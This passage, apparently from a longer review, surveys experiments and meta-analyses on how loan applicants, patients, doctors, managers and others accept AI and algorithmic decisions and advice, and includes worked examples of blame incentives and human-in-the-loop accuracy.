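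The result in the second row is less stable. Attitudes and behaviour hardly differed at first (−0.12 and −0.17), and the gap appeared only when Li and colleagues adjusted for factors such as whether participants earned money for accuracy. They also estimated the two differences separately, finding that people are less favourable towards AI when it acts alone and when researchers measure behaviour rather than attitudes. These estimates do not show whether people who prefer an AI as decision-maker go on to use its advice.

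In this meta-analysis, Li and colleagues define "behaviour" as deciding to use an AI and starting to do so, which is different from relying on it. By that definition, a loan officer who consults the model on every file and then overrules it has accepted the AI.

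## People about whom the decision is made

Much of the evidence that people accept automated decisions comes from people the decisions are about, such as loan applicants, or from people who imagine themselves in that position. This evidence applies to decision support only if people judge an algorithm in much the same way when they use it to make decisions as when it makes decisions about them.

### Rating and choosing a decision-maker

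A survey experiment with 958 people from the Dutch population, first described in *Automated Decision-Making Fairness in an AI-driven World*, used scenarios from the media, health and the justice system. When asked about automated decisions in society generally, participants worried about the risks and had mixed opinions about fairness and usefulness. But they often rated specific decisions by an AI as highly as those of human experts, or higher.

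This was only a tendency. The researchers excluded 818 of the 2,874 responses (28%) based on a check of whether participants had taken in the scenario, but most results stayed the same when they included these responses. Sele and Chugunova found a similar contrast between general opinions and specific choices.

People's reasons for judging an AI fair or unfair have little to do with using one. In *Who is the fairest of them all?*, Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020) report that people mentioned emotions, the role of the programmer, and the expectation that an AI works from data and calculation. An applicant may be glad that a model has no feelings about her, but that doesn't matter to an officer estimating a machine's value with the model's help if the estimate is wrong.

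Other researchers let people choose between a human and an algorithm. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, American law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey experiment with about 4,000 people. Each respondent read about one decision, which was whether they would win a coffee-shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or have to pay a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm, described the cost, speed, accuracy and information used for both, and asked whether the respondent wanted to switch.

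Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. That figure hides a good deal of movement:

| What varied | Share choosing the algorithm |
| --- | --- |
| The algorithm offered a better price, or the same price as the human | 61% or 43% |
| The algorithm was faster, or as fast as the human | 57% or 48% |
| The survey first assigned the algorithm, or first assigned the human | 62% or 42% |

Many of these preferences were weak, as the last row shows. A random starting point moved the share choosing the algorithm by 20 percentage points, while the overall preference for algorithms was only about two points above an even split. When one option had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% picked the more accurate option. With no information about accuracy, 65% picked the human.

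Bambauer and Risch conclude that people are more likely to want a human in the loop as the stakes rise. In their survey, 56.4% of respondents chose the algorithm for the coffee gift card and 44% for the traffic fine. However, 58.4% chose it for the bank loan, which presumably matters more to most people than the gift card. The fine was also the only punishment among the four decisions, and people may want a human there because they hope to talk their way out of it. The survey also made respondents choose between a human and an algorithm, so it didn't offer a human in the loop.

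### Being accepted or refused by an algorithm

People choose a decision-maker before they know the outcome, and they may feel differently afterwards. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues report ten studies of how consumers react to favourable and unfavourable decisions about themselves. Participants learned whether a company had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a membership, and whether an algorithm or an employee had decided. They then gave their opinion of the company.

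Participants reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a person. The difference was smaller for rejections, and Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, describes customers as equally unhappy with rejections from either. Managers had predicted a different pattern.

The researchers attribute this to how people explain the outcome to themselves. According to Rotterdam School of Management's (2022) summary, customers find it easier to take credit for an acceptance if a person granted it, because a person might have seen something special in them. After a rejection, they want to blame someone else, and they can blame an algorithm about as easily as an employee.

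A loan officer has no such reason to prefer a colleague's recommendation to a model's, because neither is a verdict on him. A recommendation that contradicts his first judgment may still threaten his self-esteem, but that is a different threat and could just as well make him resent the colleague more. A preference is unlikely to carry over to a role where the reason for it is absent.

In one of the ten studies, customers still reacted less positively to being accepted by an algorithm when told that a person monitored it but did not make the decision. A lender could therefore add an overseer to its automated process and find that applicants like it no better. This doesn't show how applicants would react to an officer who decides with the model's advice, because the observer only watched and did not choose whom to accept.

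### The same people as users and as subjects

All of these studies put participants in the position of the person being decided about. To find out whether their preferences hold for users, researchers have to ask about both roles. Psychologists in Berlin did so in three online experiments between November 2020 and April 2021. Participants first worked with a source of support and then imagined that it was assessing them.

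In the loan experiment, participants read about ten fictional applicants, including their jobs, debts, securities and requested loan amounts. For each applicant they saw a recommendation to grant the loan in full, in part or not at all, and then made the final decision themselves. In the X-ray experiment, they estimated how much of a simulated scan was bright enough to be possibly malignant. The third experiment had much the same visual task, but participants judged containers at a chemical plant and saw no personal information about anyone.

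The experimenters randomly assigned participants to receive recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision-support system with a fixed algorithm, or an experienced colleague. They described each source as more than 90% reliable. Half the participants received ten correct recommendations, and the other half received nine correct ones and one obvious mistake, such as a full loan for somebody with no job and heavy debts.

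Afterwards, participants rated their trust in their source from 0 to 100. They also rated whether they would want such a source to judge them on its own, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). The chemical plant experiment did not involve assessing people, so its participants instead imagined living near a storage site for the containers.

| Experiment (participants) | Trust as a user: AI / conventional system / colleague | Willingness to be judged: AI / conventional system / colleague |
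| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans (281) | 76 / 78 / 85 | 3.68 / 3.93 / 2.79 |
| X-rays (268) | 66 / 70 / 83 | 2.35 / 3.10 / 2.19 |
| Chemical plant (274) | 67 / 67 / 79 | 3.30 / 3.03 / 2.35 |

As users, participants trusted the colleague more than either technical system in all three experiments. When they imagined being judged, they trusted the colleague least in all three, but only for loans did both systems score significantly higher than the colleague. For X-rays only the conventional system did, and at the chemical plant only the AI did.

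All the scores for being judged are below 4, the middle of the scale, so participants were not keen to have any of these sources judge them alone. They merely objected less to the technical systems. Each participant rated only one source, so these are comparisons between groups, not choices between sources.

The researchers suggest that people may value broad expertise and intuition in a source they work with, but care more about consistency and freedom from personal bias in one that makes decisions about them. A person can hold both views without contradiction if, for example, they believe that experienced loan officers know a great deal but are also prejudiced. They might then want to work with a loan officer but not want one to decide their own application.

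Responsibility may also matter. In the loan experiment, participants agreed more strongly that the colleague took responsibility for his actions than that the AI did (5.1 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale). An officer who has to defend a decision might well value a colleague who would share the blame.

The human in these experiments was an experienced colleague, whereas the human advisers in Logg and colleagues' experiments were mostly ordinary participants. This difference could explain why users favoured the human here, but it can't explain the reversal, because participants had the same colleague in mind when they answered both questions.

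In the loan experiment, participants trusted the colleague about 8 points more than the AI, but the source had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the recommendations. One obvious mistake made them follow the recommendations less closely, and this effect was no larger for the technical systems than for the colleague.

The experimenters also excluded 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. The excluded people made up between 13 and 21% of those who were shown the mistake. The remaining participants may therefore have been more critical of their sources than ordinary users.

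### A reversal and a difference in size

A reversal is stronger evidence against transfer than a difference in size. Suppose applicants favour the model over a loan officer, and a manager wants to predict how officers will see it. He might reason that officers feel the same way but less strongly:

officers' preference = k × applicants' preference

If k is 0.5 or 0.1, the survey of applicants exaggerates the officers' enthusiasm but gets its direction right. The manager can allow for this by being cautious, perhaps by buying the model for one branch first. But no positive k fits the loan experiment, in which the AI led the colleague by 0.89 points among people imagining being judged and trailed by 8.4 points among users. However heavily the manager discounted the applicants' answers, he would still wrongly predict whom officers trust more.

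He could not simply invert the applicants' answers either. The three experiments would put k for the AI at about −9, −105 and −13. The middle value is so extreme because the AI had almost no lead as a judge of X-rays, so a small random change in that lead would change k enormously.

Differences in the size of a preference can also easily come from how it was measured. The two questions used different scales, so we can't tell whether 8.4 points out of 100 is more or less than 0.89 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A less sensitive question will make a preference look weaker. The direction of a preference doesn't depend on the units, so a reversal is harder to attribute to the scale.

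The cause is still unclear. The first question was about a source that had only advised participants, and the second was about the source judging them "exclusively", so both the participants' role and the source's authority changed. One question was also about trust, while the other was about what participants would like. A user might trust a colleague's advice more than a machine's and still think that applicants are better off with the machine.

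The change in authority probably did not help the AI. Chugunova and Sele suggest that people resist automated decision-makers more than automated advisers. If so, giving the source sole authority should have made the AI look worse compared with the colleague, but it looked better. This makes it more likely that the change of role mattered, although only an experiment that used the same question in both roles and varied authority separately could establish that.

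This uncertainty about the cause matters less for the manager, because the role, the authority and the question also all change at once when he uses an applicant survey to predict how officers will receive the model. The Berlin experiments show that such a prediction can get even the direction wrong.

### When the machine only advises

Some experimenters have instead kept people as patients or onlookers and changed the machine's role from deciding to advising. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that consumers were less likely to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. Consumers were also less sensitive to differences in providers' performance when one of the providers was automated. The main reason was what the researchers call "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular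 about one's own case. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more resistant to AI care.

This resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a decision by a human provider. NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi teaches, describes the arrangement slightly differently, as an automated provider with additional input from a physician. A patient might care whether the doctor or the AI makes the final decision.

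Longoni and colleagues also found no resistance to medical AI when people considered care for somebody else. Doctors always decide about somebody else, so this is a further reason not to assume that they share patients' attitudes. The study participants were consumers, though, and a doctor may distrust an AI for professional reasons unrelated to feeling unique.

Critics who reanalysed the data argued that people preferred the human only when the two providers had performed equally well, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it was better. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that this resistance is one consideration among several. A patient can dislike the idea of an AI and still choose it for its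 record, much as respondents in the Brookings survey did when the AI offered a better price. So a lender or hospital cannot infer the effect of an advisory role from such experiments without knowing how good people thought each option was.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make life-and-death decisions. For decisions in traffic, the average was 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program. The gap was smaller in a story where risky surgery on a child turned out well, with 3.43 for the doctor and 2.71 for the machine. People can therefore object to a machine making the decision even when the outcome is good.

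Their seventh study, the vignette with the advised doctor mentioned earlier, used the same story about surgery. Of 100 participants, 4 chose the machine, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor advised by the machine. So 96 wanted a human to make the decision, and 68 wanted the machine to have some part in it.

If people had been offered only the first two options, a large majority would presumably have chosen the doctor, and a researcher could have concluded that people want machines kept out of such decisions. With the third option available, most people wanted the machine's advice. This is a clear reason not to use opinions of automated decisions to predict opinions of decision support, since doing so here would have underestimated acceptance.

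But choosing a doctor advised by the machine was also an easy compromise. It combined the other two options, and the story mentioned no cost, delay or risk that the machine might mislead the doctor. Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive and point out that nearly a third of participants still wanted the doctor to decide without the machine.

Limiting a machine to advice doesn't always satisfy people. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite earlier research in which people preferred doctors who did not consult an algorithm before making a medical decision. Perhaps consulting one made a doctor look less competent, which would matter more to people judging the doctor than to people judging the machine. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments by Myers and Everett (2025), in which 2,604 participants were wary of AI as a moral adviser.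 They were especially wary when its advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed for the greatest overall benefit even if that harmed some individuals. Whether people accept an adviser can thus depend on what it recommends as well as on how much authority it has.

None of the people in these studies was a doctor treating a patient. A patient may be happy with a doctor who ignores everything an AI recommends, or with one who copies every recommendation without reading it, so learning how doctors use such advice requires experiments with doctors.

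### How decision subjects see human intervention

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied the human's role in more detail. Their case was a system the city of Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists. Nineteen judged how capable the decision-maker was by whether it included a human, and 13 judged how good its intentions were in the same way.

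The researchers then showed 223 people online a description of the process and asked them to consider it from the perspective of someone affected. In the automated version, the AI evaluated a reported property and its output determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the other version, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and decided whether to send the letter. The descriptions also varied in whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities and whether its data came from public registers or cameras.

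Participants rated the version with the civil servant higher in every respect. Whether a human made the decision explained 32% of the variation in ratings of the decision-maker's ability, 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence. On a scale from −3 to 3, benevolence averaged −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, so people saw even the human version as somewhat unkind. They rated the human version about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

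Yurrita and colleagues attribute the gain in fairness to the higher ratings of ability and integrity. The statistics are consistent with this explanation, but participants answered all of these questions one after another, so a good overall impression of the process could have raised all the answers. The kind of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own on perceived integrity.

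Two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between automated and mixed arrangements. In those studies, the human supervised the AI, checking either every decision or only those in which the AI had low confidence. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that their result differs because the human in their scenario made the decision and the AI only informed it. The marketing experiment with the passive observer fits this explanation. But the explanation still needs a direct test, because Yurrita and colleagues did not include a supervising human and measured people's impressions differently from the earlier researchers.

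If this is right, it also supports one reading of Chugunova and Sele's hypothesis, that people want some human to have authority, not necessarily themselves. A property owner, like the participants who chose the advised doctor, has no authority of her own to keep.

European data-protection law treats human intervention as a safeguard for the people a decision is about, but participants in this experiment had only a description of that intervention to judge. Yurrita and colleagues warn that a civil servant may rely too heavily on the AI and merely confirm its output. Even then, property owners could receive the same description and rate the process as equally fair.

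## Professionals who answer for the decision

Loan officers and civil servants differ from most participants in the studies discussed so far because they know their field and have to answer for their decisions. An expert may have good reason to trust her own judgment over a model's, while someone who fears blame may want a recommendation to point to, even a poor one. Few experiments study people who have both expertise and real responsibility, and some that study responsibility use students or online workers who only imagine having the job.

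### Doctors and a cancer calculator

British family doctors (GPs) can use a calculator called QCancer, which uses a patient's personal details, risk factors and symptoms to estimate the probability that they have cancer. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, tested how much it changes GPs' own estimates. They gave 157 GPs, who had 14 years' experience on average, descriptions of 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, the GP estimated how many of 100 similar patients would have the disease, then saw QCancer's estimate and answered again. GPs who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so ignoring the advice saved no effort.

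The GPs' initial estimates differed from QCancer's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and their final estimates differed by 6.4 points. Their average weight on advice was 0.54, compared with 0.15 to 0.30 for the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment. So expertise alone does not make people dismiss an algorithm.

The weight the GPs gave the algorithm doesn't show algorithm appreciation either, because the experiment had no human adviser. They might have moved just as far towards a cancer specialist's estimate. They had also volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms, and most already had a good opinion of cancer calculators.

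### An average that describes few answers

GPs rarely gave their own estimate and QCancer's roughly equal weight, even though the overall weight was 0.54. Only 12% of the answers had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In 29.0% of answers the GP ignored QCancer completely, and in 27.2% the GP adopted its estimate exactly.

Suppose a GP first estimates a patient's risk at 30% and QCancer puts it at 10%. With a weight of 0.54, the GP would revise the estimate to about 19%. If 100 GPs started at 30% and responded in the same proportions as in the experiment, 29 would stay at 30%, 27 would move to 10%, and only 12 would finish near the middle. The calculator would leave more than a quarter of the assessments unchanged, but a health official who knew only the average might think it influenced all of them to some extent.

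These extremes could arise because some doctors follow the calculator and others don't, or because each doctor follows it for some patients and not for others. A rough calculation from the spread of the weights and the confidence interval around their average suggests that both contribute, with about half of the variation between doctors and the rest between one doctor's answers for different patients.

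Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight to give QCancer would have been close to 1. QCancer draws on the records of very many patients, and it uses almost all the information in the descriptions. By that standard, the GPs relied on it too little. In a real consultation, though, a GP can examine the patient, order tests and remember earlier visits, so the best weight may well be lower.

A revised estimate also does not necessarily change what happens to the patient. A GP who refers everyone with a risk above 3% would refer the patient in the example whether the estimate was 30% or 10%.

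### When the calculator disagreed

In an earlier study of 15 GPs, which Pálfi and colleagues cite, experienced doctors said they ignored the calculator when it conflicted with their own judgment. The 157 GPs, however, moved their estimates more when they started further from QCancer's, by about 0.67 points for each extra point of distance. This rate fell only slightly as the distance grew, from 0.78 when the two estimates almost agreed to about 0.62 when they were 40 points apart.

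The GPs seem to have given distant advice more weight than close advice, although Pálfi and colleagues conclude the opposite from this slight decline. On average, the GPs closed 10.2 of the 16.5 points, or 62% of the total distance. That can exceed the average weight of 54% only if they tended to move a larger proportion of the way when the advice was further off. Perhaps they often left small differences alone, since a GP who has estimated 4% has little reason to change it when the calculator gives 3%. Some of the advice they ignored may therefore have barely differed from their own estimates.

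About half of the GPs had first read that the algorithm, QCancer, was based on data from 2.5 million patients and estimated a higher risk for people with cancer than for people without it about 90% of the time. These GPs moved 0.4 points further than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simpler analysis that ignored the distance from the advice found a difference of 1.4 points (p = 0.07), so the experiment does not prove that such information is useless.

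Still, this result suggests that a lender may not increase reliance on its model by publishing the model's accuracy, although the experiment by Cillo and colleagues suggests it would. The description may have added little because the GPs already trusted cancer calculators. The 90% figure also measures how well QCancer ranks patients, not how far off an estimate of 12% might be.

Pálfi and colleagues limit their conclusions to risk calculators of this kind. Doctors can ask a language model to explain its advice and respond to their objections. This might make the advice more persuasive or its mistakes easier to notice, so the GPs' weight of 0.54 is a poor guide to how doctors would use a language model.

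### Managers who could blame their adviser

None of the GPs had to answer for a missed cancer. *Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, reports an experiment that did involve blame. Its participants were 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, who each had a budget and supervised at least one employee. They played the head of a business unit that makes walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales. They received a recommended forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI and could change it. The recommendation was the same in both cases, and was deliberately made bad by using a method unsuited to rising sales.

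Managers read that the board would question their competence if their forecast was more than 10% off, and that they would then have to write a justification of at least 200 characters. But in two of the four groups, managers who left the adviser's recommendation unchanged would be excused from writing one, no matter how wrong the recommendation turned out to be.

| Adviser | Average change to the recommendation, without / with the excuse | Average forecast error, without / with the excuse |
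| --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert | 5.05% / 2.76% | 16.98% / 18.40% |
| AI | 5.18% / 5.99% | 16.96% / 16.97% |

Without the excuse, managers changed the expert's forecast and the AI's by about the same amount. With it, they changed the expert's forecast about half as much, and their errors rose slightly, though possibly by chance. The excuse did not make managers follow the AI more closely on average.

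The managers considered the AI as competent as the expert and trusted both about equally. A survey of their opinions would therefore not have shown that they used the two advisers differently when following advice protected them from blame.

Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than an AI. In line with this, managers who could use the AI as an excuse changed its forecast less if they considered it socially competent (4.5%, compared with 6.9% for the others). But this comparison included only 33 managers, and the social competence scale came from a questionnaire about how comfortable people feel with robots. Having an excuse made managers feel less responsible for the forecast whether the adviser was the expert or the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI cannot take the blame.

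The managers may simply have wanted to avoid writing. Aschauer and colleagues reply that this would have affected both advisers equally. That is reasonable, but the evidence that the excuse worked differently for the two advisers is weak (p = 0.059). They also excluded 82 of the 225 managers for failing questions about the instructions, which left 56 with the excuse and 87 without it. The excuse may therefore have made the instructions harder to understand, and the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

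The incentive to be accurate was small too. By a rough calculation, managers who could blame the expert each lost about five cents from their extra error. A real manager would lose more from a bad forecast, but would also face worse consequences than having to write two or three sentences.

### Delegating promotions and dismissals

People can also escape an unpleasant decision by handing it over entirely. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, expected people to do this more readily when employees might lose their jobs than when they might be promoted. Their 288 participants were graduate students and young professionals in Germany who imagined being a senior manager in a large company, rather than personnel managers with experience of such decisions.

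Participants had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers. Some read that the company would promote engineers who scored above a threshold, and others that it would dismiss those who scored below one. Before starting, they could choose to let an algorithm make all ten predictions. Some participants had first watched the algorithm in ten practice rounds, in which it made errors but was about as accurate as people.

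| Share delegating to the algorithm | Promotions | Dismissals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had not seen the algorithm perform | 22 of 77 (29%) | 25 of 81 (31%) |
| Had seen the algorithm perform | 6 of 59 (10%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

25% of participants delegated dismissals to the algorithm and 21% delegated promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the algorithm perform had a larger effect, cutting the share who delegated from 30% to 15%. This matches what Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015, using a procedure that Maasland and Weißmüller copied closely.

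The experiment is a weak test of whether people delegate to avoid blame. Nobody lost a job, and no employee or superior could blame the participant. Participants only predicted performance, and the company's threshold determined who would be dismissed. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the odds of delegating are twice as high for dismissals.

Responsibility for other people can also make someone unwilling to hand over a decision. *Hiding Behind Machines* reviews experiments in which people were reluctant to let an algorithm decide when the decision also affected a third party. A personnel manager might feel that it is irresponsible to leave a dismissal to software, even if he would much rather not make the decision himself.

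### Handing over a decision and having an excuse

In the personnel experiment, participants who delegated gave up their predictions before seeing the algorithm's. They could then answer complaints about the result by saying that the algorithm had decided. Delegating can shift blame, at least when one person delegates to another. Maasland and Weißmüller cite earlier experiments in which those affected blamed the person who carried out a decision instead of the one who had delegated it.

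The managers in the sales experiment remained answerable for their forecast, and they could cite the adviser's recommendation in their defense only if they had not changed it. Fear of blame can therefore affect whether people hand a decision to an algorithm, but in decision support it affects how willing they are to depart from a recommendation they have already seen.

A preference for or against automated decisions doesn't directly show how a professional will use AI as decision support. A loan officer who would let a model decide in order to avoid blame gains less from using it as support, because the decision is still his. Another officer may refuse to hand over any decision but copy the model's recommendations to protect himself.

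Suppose the model recommends refusing a loan, but the second officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the applicant would repay it. A wrong refusal and a wrong approval would cost the lender the same. The officer, however, expects 10 units of trouble if he overrules the model and the applicant defaults, and only 3 if he follows it and the lender loses a good customer. These are his expected costs:

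overruling the model = 0.3 × 10 = 3.0  
following the model = 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

He refuses the loan even though he thinks the model is probably wrong. He would overrule it only if he thought the chance of repayment was above 10/13, or about 77%. A manager who saw how rarely he overruled the model might conclude that he was very confident in it.

A lender can create this incentive without meaning to. If officers must give written reasons for overruling the model but not for following it, they have the same excuse as the managers in the experiment. Requiring reasons for a random sample of all decisions would weaken that excuse, but it would also take more of the officers' time.

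### Having to justify an estimate

People who expect to justify a decision may also choose the adviser that seems easiest to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. One group needed the value to decide whether to sell, and the other needed it for a business loan application. The researchers wanted to draw conclusions about managers and auditors, but they did not require participants to be either.

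Participants made an estimate, then received one from an online valuation algorithm or a human estate agent. The advice was always 6% below their first estimate. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price. In the table, the weights that sellers gave the agent's advice are approximate because they were calculated from averages that combine both advisers.

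| Weight on advice | Algorithm | Estate agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether to sell, no accuracy rate | 0.53 | about 0.57 |
| Deciding whether to sell, accuracy rate given | 0.65 | about 0.67 |
| Loan application, no accuracy rate | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Loan application, accuracy rate given | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Without an accuracy rate, loan applicants gave the algorithm much more weight than sellers did. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people use an algorithm to appear objective. In a further experiment, participants whose goal was objectivity favoured the algorithm over the human more than those whose goal was accuracy. Caution seems less likely to explain the applicants' behaviour. If they had wanted a lower valuation because it is safer on a form that a lender will check, they should also have moved further than sellers towards the agent's lower valuation, and they hardly did.

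Loan applicants gave the algorithm more weight than the agent until they learned the accuracy rate, and then they gave the agent more. The agent's weight rose from 0.58 to 0.79, while the algorithm's barely changed. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of valuations that miss, and hold misses against an algorithm more than against a person. Like the GPs, these loan applicants responded little to a 90% accuracy rate for an algorithm.

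This evidence is modest because the loan applicants felt only slightly more pressure than the sellers to justify using the advice (3.8 compared with 3.4 on a seven-point scale). It also conflicts with earlier experiments on financial reporting. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that these mostly found that people discounted an algorithm's advice more than a human's, especially when the risk of an inspection was high. In one of them, auditors who had heard about errors by specialists discounted evidence from an AI more than evidence from a human specialist.

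Perhaps people favour whichever adviser their audience will accept. A website's valuation may look impartial to a lender, while a company's board may find it more natural to blame a marketing expert than software. If so, a loan officer's preference for an algorithm could change when the officer gets a new superior, even if the model and the loans stay the same. None of these experiments varied the audience's attitude to algorithms, which would test this directly.

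### Paying for accuracy

Employers can also make people care about a result by tying their pay to it. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (*Management Science*, 2026), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues studied nearly 1,500 people who estimated prices. About two thirds of them received an algorithm's advice, and the rest had none. Their average age was about 25, so few can have been experienced managers. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for better estimates, and others competed for pay in a tournament.

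People who received advice relied more on the algorithm under performance pay and the tournament than under fixed pay. Greiner and colleagues contrast this with experiments from 1986 and 1990, in which financial incentives seemed to lead people to put unproductive effort into their own judgment instead of using a decision aid.

A bonus for accuracy and a fear of blame can both make people follow advice more closely. But when someone can see that the advice is bad, the bonus gives them a reason to correct it, while fear of blame gives them a reason not to if they would be excused only for leaving the recommendation unchanged. If a lender introduced both at once and its loan officers began to rely more on its model, it might be unable to tell whether they found the advice useful or were protecting themselves. Comparing how often officers change good and bad recommendations would help distinguish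 the two.

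## When the recommendation is wrong

Participants in a study of fully automated decisions can approve of an algorithm or object to it, but they cannot accept or reject its individual answers. Such a study therefore cannot measure how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In decision support, this ability largely determines whether involving a person makes decisions better or worse.

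### Accuracy with a human in the loop

Loan officers who approve or refuse applications choose between two options. Three numbers determine how often they are right when a model advises them:

- a is the share of the model's recommendations that are right
- r is the share of right recommendations that the officers accept
- s is the share of wrong recommendations that the officers reject

With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, so

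assisted accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s

Suppose the model is right on 80% of files and the officers reject 30% of its wrong recommendations. If they accept 95% of its right ones, their accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82. If they accept only 85%, it is 0.74. When the model decides alone, every recommendation takes effect, so accuracy is 0.80 whether or not people like the model.

The officers do better than the model alone when a·r + (1 − a)·s > a. Subtracting a·r from both sides gives

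(1 − a)·s > a·(1 − r)

The left side is the share of all files on which officers correct the model, and the right side is the share on which they wrongly override it. Out of 1,000 files, the model gets 200 wrong, and the officers correct 60 of these. They wrongly override 40 recommendations if r is 0.95 and 120 if r is 0.85. If r is 0.925, they wrongly override 60, the same number they correct.

In other words, more than half of the officers' overrides must be right. A lender would struggle to check this from its own records because applicants it refuses never get the chance to repay.

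The condition also becomes harder to meet as models improve. Officers must reject wrong recommendations more than four times as often as right ones if the model is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times as often if it is right 95% of the time. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the result in fields from baggage screening to medical diagnosis, where a person and a more accurate AI together often do worse than the AI alone. It suggests that people responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute to it.

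How often people follow recommendations does not show how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and users who follow it two thirds of the time. The users could be right in every case or in only a third, depending on which recommendations they reject. Officers who follow the 80% accurate model on 90% of files could be right on anywhere from 70% to 90% of all files.

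The rates r and s cover every file, whereas the rates in the earlier table of Officers A and B left out files where the officer's first decision matched the model's. As a result, r and s do not show whether the recommendations influenced the officer. An officer who never looks at the recommendations and is right on 70% of files, whether the recommendation is right or wrong, has an r and an s of 0.70, so he is counted as rejecting most of the wrong recommendations even though he read none of them.

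### Wrong advice before and after a first judgment

Sele and Chugunova's participants failed to correct the worst recommendations, but this was not automation bias, because they had hardly any information showing that the recommendations were wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave participants such information in the two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

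The task was modelled on RisCanvi, a system that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read about three criminal cases, with seven witness statements that pointed towards either innocence or guilt. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

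One group saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgment without the rating on the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. Participants could answer high, medium or low.

In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong rating agreed with the witnesses, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. But this advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the rating too. The table shows how many people gave each answer when they had to confirm or change their judgment.

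| Answer with the wrong rating on the screen | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the witnesses | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Chose "medium" | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
| Agreed with the AI | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

The difference in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer, so a researcher who counted only them would have found little automation bias. But among those who made a judgment before seeing the AI's rating, the number who agreed with the witnesses fell from 49 to 32 after they saw it. The wrong advice seems to have made people doubt the right answer more often than it persuaded them of the wrong one. A loan officer cannot choose "medium", although he can ask for more documents.

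In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases with clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three. This time, people rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). Where the witnesses indicated innocence, people who had seen the wrong AI rating gave an average of 28, compared with 18 for those who had not. Where the witnesses indicated guilt, the averages were 71 and 80. Among people who could see the AI's rating, making a judgment before seeing it again made no detectable difference. All three of these cases were answered correctly by 31% of those who judged first and 30% of those who did not.

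If a lender asks officers to record a decision before they see the model's, that first decision will therefore be free of the model's influence. But these experiments give little reason to expect a better final decision unless someone uses the first decision.

Agudo and colleagues contrast the low compliance in their experiments with reports that Catalan officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. That figure alone does not establish automation bias, since officials would also rarely disagree with a system that was usually right. But only 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend, and officials do not see this figure when they use the system. They may well be accepting many warnings they would question if they knew how often such warnings were wrong.

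### More caution without better judgment

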